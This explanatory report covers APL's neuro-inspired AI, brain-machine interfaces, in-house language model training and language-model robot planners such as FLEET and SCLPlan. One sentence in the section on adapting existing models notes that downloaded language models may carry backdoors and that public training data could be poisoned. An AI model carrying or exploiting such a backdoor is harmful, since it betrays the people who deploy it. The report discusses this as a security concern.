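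The model had 141 neurons of five types, with connections based on those in real flies. It learned about landmarks as it moved, by adjusting the weight *w* between each landmark neuron and each compass neuron:

change in *w* = *η* × *r* × (*a* × *c* + *b* − *w*)

Here *r* is the activity of the landmark neuron, *c* is the recent activity of the compass neuron, and *η*, *a* and *b* are constants. The connection between the two neurons changes only when the landmark neuron is active. When both are active, the connection tends to shift in favor of the compass neuron's direction, so the landmark can later pull the bump back to the right place.

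The researchers tested the model in simulation and then on camera and motion-sensor data from a small wheeled robot, which moved around an arena with three colored landmarks. They compared the learning model with a version that used only turning speed and with one whose landmark weights they had calculated in advance. Learning reduced the heading error from 0.93 to 0.80 radians, or 14%, on the robot's data and by 38% in a simulation with similar movement. The precalculated weights did best in both settings.

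The circuit works, but its error of 0.80 radians, or about 46 degrees, is far too large for most navigation. The 14% gain is relative to the same network without learning, not to standard navigation software. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit doesn't yet perform as well as traditional methods.

Its main appeal is that it uses little power. Robinson and colleagues estimate that a specialized chip could run the network on about 19 millionths of a watt, whereas hardware for full mapping and navigation needs around 2 watts. But full mapping does much more than the network, and the estimate covers only the network's calculations.

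The study's precalculated weights relied mainly on distant landmarks, whose direction changes little as an animal moves, while the learning rule failed to ignore nearby ones. The team proposed a modified rule that should ignore nearby landmarks better, and biologists could test whether flies use a similar rule.

### Does brain wiring improve AI?

Other APL experiments provide better evidence of a benefit. Johnson and colleagues describe a form of replay based on feedback connections in the fly's memory center. It improved accuracy by more than 20% when a network learned groups of images in stages, a standard test of forgetting, but the same biological features made performance worse when the network trained on all the images at once. The team also restricted a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, according to connection patterns in the mammalian cortex. The network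 became more robust on the most heavily distorted images in a standard test and needed less than a tenth as many adjustable parameters in its attention layers.

These gains are real, but they are specific and come from small image tests. They also don't show that copying wiring is enough. In the compass study, all three versions had the fly's wiring, so the comparison can't show whether a different network of the same size would have done as well. Johnson and colleagues mention the debate over whether studying biological intelligence can help AI, and argue that it has before, since early neural networks and image classifiers drew on neuroscience.

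A faithful model of a brain can succeed as biology without offering engineers anything better than they already have. Srini Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, whose team modeled the fly's visual system from its connectome, told WRVO (2024) that the aim was "not to build the world's best motion detector" but to find one that works as the fly's does.

### Connecting people to machines

The center's work on neural interfaces often aims to restore lost movement or sensation. Its best-documented device is the Modular Prosthetic Limb, a robotic arm and hand that is older than the center. APL developed the limb with money from DARPA's Revolutionizing Prosthetics program, and an APL article on the program's third phase appeared in 2013.

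In a later experiment, a man used two of these limbs to feed himself. *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* (Handelman, Osborn and colleagues, 2022) describes the work, which APL and the National Institutes of Health funded. The participant was 49 and had injured his spinal cord about 30 years earlier. He could partly move his shoulders and elbows but had little or no movement in his fingers. Surgeons had implanted six sets of electrodes in the movement and touch areas on both sides of his brain.

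The participant tried to make simple gestures, and software interpreted the resulting brain signals as directions. Trying to open his hand meant "up", for example, and trying to pinch meant "down". The software chose among four gestures and rest for each hand. It was right 63.5% of the time for the left hand and 67.6% for the right, compared with 20% for guessing. This is far from the machines envisioned in the roadmap, which would share a person's thoughts.

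Placing a knife and fork takes 12 controls, for the position and angle of each robotic hand. The participant could operate no more than four at once, so the robot handled the others and carried out most of the task. For instance, it moved the fork near a pastry, and he chose where to stab. He then chose where to cut. After the robot brought the piece close to his face, he guided it into his mouth. The researchers had given the robot the approximate locations of the plate, the food and his mouth.

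He succeeded fully in 7 of 37 trials, all in one session. In 7 others he cut the pastry but the piece fell off the fork, and in 11 the fork never touched the food. The low success rate is partly misleading because the team used most of the trials to adjust the system. The experiment shows that crude brain signals can be useful when a capable robot handles the rest of the task. But it had only one participant and a robot set up in advance for the task, so it can't show how well the method would work in an ordinary kitchen.

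Johns Hopkins APL's *New Advances in Neural Interfaces Research at Johns Hopkins* (2022) links this line of research to the center through Francesco Tenore, a neuroengineer there and a co-author of the feeding study. It also describes a trial in which one person used the prosthetic limb at home for nine weeks. Data from sensors in the limb showed that the person's control improved over time. In a separate study of people with a retinal disease, APL researchers stimulated points on the retina one after another instead of all at once. This helped participants tell simple shapes apart, such as squares of different sizes, but not letters.

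According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Neural Interfaces*, researchers from the center, other parts of APL and Johns Hopkins Medicine are working on wearable optical sensors to measure brain activity without surgery. One design would use light to detect the tiny movements of small groups of neurons through the scalp and skull.

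## Language models for government work and for directing robots

According to the 2020 roadmap, people would be able to direct machines in ordinary language years before they could do it by thought. Large language models have made using ordinary language practical enough to try. One group at the center has trained its own models for government use, while APL's roboticists use existing models to turn a person's request into a plan for robots.

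### Training language models from scratch

In April 2026 Johns Hopkins APL announced that it could build a language model "from the ground up." Samuel Barham, a researcher at the center, led the work with his colleagues Ted Staley and Sam Scheck, and APL funded it internally.

Government data may be classified at several levels or come from specialized sensors in unusual formats. Commercial models learn mostly from broad, general data, which APL argues makes them prone to inventing facts about specialized subjects. APL also argues that these models aren't equipped for classified data or restricted networks, and that more capable models alone would not solve the problem.

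The team first chose a size for its models using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers often use these formulas to predict how good a model will be, but APL used its own to predict how long training would take on a given number of Nvidia DGX H100 computers. The team settled on one model with a billion parameters and another with two billion.

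Next, the team converted open data sets to a single format and divided them into one to two trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The data covered general knowledge, with extra material on math, engineering and foreign languages. No existing open-source tool met all the requirements, so the team wrote software to blend data sets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and stream them to the model in small pieces. This let the researchers control and reproduce the mixture.

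The team also had to deal with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's loss that can ruin a training run. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so it should fall during training. Barham said the team used statistical techniques from recent papers to predict and prevent these spikes, but APL has not named the papers.

Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *ZClip*, describe one technique of this kind. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which determines how the model's weights will change. ZClip keeps a running average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the gradient's size *g*, and uses them to judge whether the latest gradient is abnormal:

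*z* = (*g* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

If *z* is above 2.5, ZClip shrinks the gradient to *μ* + (2.5² ÷ *z*) × *σ*. Suppose the average late in training is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, and a gradient of 0.9 appears. Its *z* is 7, so ZClip cuts it to about 0.29. A fixed limit of 1.0 would have left it unchanged. Kumar and colleagues tested ZClip on a one-billion-parameter model with a high learning rate, so each step changed the weights a lot. Training failed both without a limit and with a fixed one, but stayed stable with ZClip.

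APL's models are tiny compared with those of leading companies. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to learn from. APL has not published a figure, but training the larger model on one to two trillion tokens would have taken roughly 1.2 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 20,000 to 40,000 times as many.

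Barham said the two-billion-parameter model performed on par with commercial models of similar size that had similar training resources. APL's announcement gives no scores and does not name the tests or the other models, so outsiders can't check the claim. The comparison also leaves out small models trained with far more resources. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes a more open project by the nonprofit EleutherAI, which assembled 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public domain text and released two models trained on it that anyone can test. One was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

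APL's health researchers are using Barham's code to develop models that help counter chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Other staff are using it to train models on several kinds of military data. APL says it can now train models with up to tens of billions of parameters. A model with detailed information about biological weapons could also help an attacker, and APL has not described how it will limit access to such models.

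### Adapting an existing model instead

APL could have started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. An agency can run such a model on an isolated network and train it further on classified documents, so secrecy alone is not a reason to train a model from scratch. The agency would also benefit from training that someone else had already paid for.

Adapting a language model to a specialized field can work well. *cosmosage* (2024) describes an assistant for cosmologists based on Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model with about seven billion parameters. Its developer trained the model further on cosmology textbooks and papers, then tuned it to answer questions. The assistant outperformed the leading general models of the time in cosmology, though general models have improved much since then.

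The center also adapts language models for government work. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the center's projects include training a model on a large body of government documents, to serve as a base for sponsors' applications, and extending systems that look up relevant documents before they answer. An APL developer has demonstrated a model that helps soldiers give critical care on the battlefield, using a graph of linked steps to keep the model on track.

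Security is a better reason to train a model from scratch, since a downloaded model could contain a backdoor and TrojAI found no reliable way to remove backdoors from language models. But APL trained its models on public data, which an attacker could also have tampered with.

The best argument for training the two small models is the expertise gained, which made the work worthwhile even if nobody ever uses them. Barham said the government needs an adviser who understands every stage of building a language model and can vet the models it uses, evaluate those of its adversaries and adapt existing ones. Someone who has fixed a failing training run probably understands these systems better than someone who has only used finished models. For most applications, though, an agency would do better to adapt a stronger open model. APL's roboticists also use other organizations' models. *Heads-Up, Hands-Off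 Medic-Robot Teaming with Foundation Models and Agentic AI* (Handelman, 2026) presents Google's open-weight Gemma 4 as a way for robots to recognize objects without custom training.

### MAESTRO and the cold bag

In April 2025, APL and Microsoft, where Llorens has worked since leaving the center, announced a collaboration on robotics and materials discovery. That September they demonstrated MAESTRO (Microsoft and APL's Ecosystem for Strategic Teaming in Robotics Operations), which uses large language models to turn one order into tasks for different robots.

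According to Johns Hopkins APL, roboticist David Patrone gave MAESTRO increasingly difficult orders in ordinary language. An early order was for a ground robot to take five steps forward. Later he asked the system to search an area and "find a cold bag". An ordinary camera can't show whether a bag is cold, so MAESTRO had to identify the robot with a thermal camera and assign it the job. It then determined how far the robot was from the bag, moved the robot into position and had it read the bag's temperature.

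APL designed the planner, built the interfaces to the different robots and provided the test area. Microsoft provided access to language models on its Azure cloud service. This arrangement is convenient for a demonstration, but a military team may lose its connection to the cloud. APL itself cites the need to work in restricted and contested environments as one reason for building language models.

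Paulhamus suggested that such designs might eventually support hundreds or thousands of robots. APL called the demonstration an initial proof of concept and published no success rates. It also mentioned more complex outdoor tests with drones and ground robots but gave no results.

Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, provide measurements for a similar planner, which APL researchers developed in a separate project funded by the Army. A language model breaks an order into tasks, estimates how long each will take and decides which must come first. It also gives each robot a fitness score *f*, from 0 to 1, for each task. Conventional scheduling software then looks for the plan with the lowest value of:

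*α* × (time to finish everything) + *β* × (sum of the robots' finishing times) + *λ* × (sum of assignment costs)

The constants *α*, *β* and *λ* set the importance of each part. Assigning a task to a robot adds a penalty of 1 ÷ (1 + *γf*), where *γ* is another constant, plus an optional penalty for travel, so the penalty is smaller for a well-suited robot. The assignments must also meet fixed rules: only a robot with the right equipment can take a task, no robot can do two tasks at once, and no task can start before the ones it depends on are finished.

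In simulations with two agents, FLEET completed 59% of its tasks. A simpler planner without the scheduler or fitness scores completed 28%, and SMART-LLM, in which one language model plans for the whole team, completed 57%. FLEET's lead over SMART-LLM is too small to mean much, but the fitness scores made a large difference on tasks that only certain agents could do, like the search for a cold bag. Adding the scheduler to the simpler planner raised success on these tasks only from 25% to 27%, while adding the fitness scores as well raised it to 67%.

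The team also tried FLEET on two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. One had a thermal camera and the other a color camera, and together they inspected a bucket of ice and a traffic cone with a heat pad under it. The researchers report less waiting between steps but give no success rate for the robots.

### Checking that an action is possible

Each robot in FLEET carries out its tasks with ConceptAgent, an earlier planner listed among the center's generative AI projects. Language models used as planners often propose actions that a robot can't perform. Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2024) address this basic weakness in *ConceptAgent*, which they later presented at the robotics conference ICRA.

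ConceptAgent checks an action's preconditions before trying it. To search a cabinet, for example, a robot may need to be close enough and have an empty gripper, and the door may need to be open. If a precondition is not met, the software stops the action and reports the unmet precondition to the language model, which can then change the plan. A language model writes the list of preconditions in advance. In one test it wrote 38, of which 37 matched items on an expert's list of 42.

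The planner also compares possible sequences of actions before choosing one. A language model suggests several next steps, and the software explores those with the highest value of:

average score so far + *c* × √(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of times the search has visited the current situation, *n* is the number of times it has tried the action, and *c* is a constant. The second term is larger for actions the search has rarely tried, which helps keep the search from settling too early on the first promising plan. A language model also scores each sequence for efficiency and relevance to the goal.

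Search and precondition checks worked best together. On 40 moderate and hard simulated household tasks, the basic planner succeeded 5% of the time. Adding search alone did not improve this, while adding precondition checks alone raised it to 12.5% and adding both raised it to 25%. This suggests that search helps little when many of the plans it considers are impossible, though 25% is only ten tasks.

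On a real Spot robot, ConceptAgent completed 6 of 30 tasks that involved moving an object from one place to another. It succeeded 40% of the time in the least cluttered rooms and 10% of the time in the others. The plans were highly accurate and the robot always reached its destination. It failed mostly because it couldn't find an object or put it down properly. The team used only one step of search in these trials, so the trials did not test the full planner.

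### Adding fixed rules

The same group later developed SCLPlan, a planner that gives engineers more control over a robot's plans. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the research in 2026. The figures below come from the 2025 version.

An engineer first describes, in an unambiguous formal language, what each action requires and what it changes. When someone gives the robot an order, a language model translates it into a formal goal. A conventional planner then looks for a full plan to reach the goal. If it can't find one, the language model proposes the next action, and the software checks it against the engineer's rules and adds missing steps where it can. The conventional planner tries again at each step, because the robot may have discovered something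 that makes a full plan possible.

The team compared the full planner with a language model alone and with a language model plus rule checks:

| Test | Language model alone | With rule checks | Full planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 household tasks in text, GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 81% | 99% |
| The same tasks, GPT-4o | 62% | 97% | 99% |
| 16 harder simulated tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 69% | 63% |
| The same tasks, GPT-4o | 31% | 75% | 94% |
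| 10 tasks on a real Spot | 50% | 70% | 100% |

The conventional planner contributed a lot to the 99% scores, choosing about four-fifths of the actions in those tests. The harder tasks included "Cook an egg", for which the robot had no "cook" action and had to work out how to use the stove. The conventional planner chose only 2% to 6% of the actions in the harder tasks, and most of the gain came from the rule checks.

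The size of the language model also matters, since a robot without a connection has to run the model on its own computer. The team repeated ten of the household tasks ten times each. The full planner succeeded every time with GPT-4o-mini, 77% of the time with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and 32% of the time with a three-billion-parameter one.

The conventional planner alone completed 3 of the 10 tasks on the real robot. In one that it failed, a person would hand over a bag only if the robot first brought a drink, a condition no engineer could have written into the rules in advance. The full planner completed all 10 tasks, which is encouraging, but a system with a 75% success rate would still do the same about 6% of the time. The result also can't be compared directly with ConceptAgent's 20%, because the tasks were different.

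Formal rules are a practical way to keep a robot's actions within set limits, as the roadmap requires. Independent evidence indicates that instructions in ordinary language are not enough. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2026) reports that adding a one-sentence constraint to standard planning problems consistently halved the performance of four leading reasoning models. This problem still partly affects SCLPlan, which relies on a language model to translate the order into a formal goal. A correct rule can also fail if the robot misjudges its surroundings, for instance by mistaking a closed door for an open one.

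### Clearing unexploded ordnance

In June 2026, Johns Hopkins APL (2026) described a project with the Navy and Army to use robots to clear unexploded bombs and other hazards from large areas such as airfields. In a 2024 call for proposals, *N0001424SC001 Amendment 01*, the Office of Naval Research had already asked for commercial technology to detect, identify and map unexploded ordnance on airfields.

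APL is adding autonomy to the Man Transportable Robotic System Increment II, a robot already widely used against explosive hazards. The robot would map an area while keeping track of its own position, plan a safe path and locate explosives from a distance. According to Christopher Korpela, a senior roboticist at the center, it could then place a charge or make the explosive safe in another way before moving on. The team is adapting navigation software that has worked in military operations. APL doesn't mention using language models in this project.

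Engineers from the two services spent several days at the center helping install and refine the robot's onboard computer. Field experiments were still under way in June, and APL had not published any results. Operators are giving feedback on the prototype, but it is unclear what they will decide once it is in service, and APL does not specify whether a person must approve each charge. Someone will also have to decide when an airfield is safe to use, and a single missed bomb could be fatal.

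### Robots as teammates

In the longer term, APL wants robots to become teammates instead of tools. In APL's *From Tool to Teammate* (2024), Corban Rivera, who led the ConceptAgent research, compares current robots to remote-controlled cars because people have to understand the surroundings, make the plan and change it when something goes wrong. APL wants robots to do more of this themselves, and to advise people and adapt to new information "without human intervention".

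APL developed ConceptGraphs with several universities and the Army Research Laboratory. The system builds a three-dimensional map of a robot's surroundings in which objects have descriptions, so a person can ask for "everything with four wheels" instead of naming each type of vehicle. When researchers showed a robot a picture of Michael Jordan and asked for something he would play with, it found a basketball. But the robot needed several minutes to scan its surroundings, and more time whenever it moved somewhere new.

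APL imagines a medic asking such a robot to find casualties on a battlefield and take them to safety. The robot would decide what "safety" means and how to get there. That leaves a lot to the robot's judgment, since moving an injured person can make the injury worse and a sheltered place may not stay safe for long.

Two years later, Handelman described a more cautious approach to medical robots. The medic keeps authority over the robot and can switch between controlling it directly, sharing control and giving it general orders. His team is starting with manikins as casualties and working toward robots that help with medical tasks under supervision. He describes FLEET and SCLPlan as "currently low-TRL", a defense term for early-stage technology.
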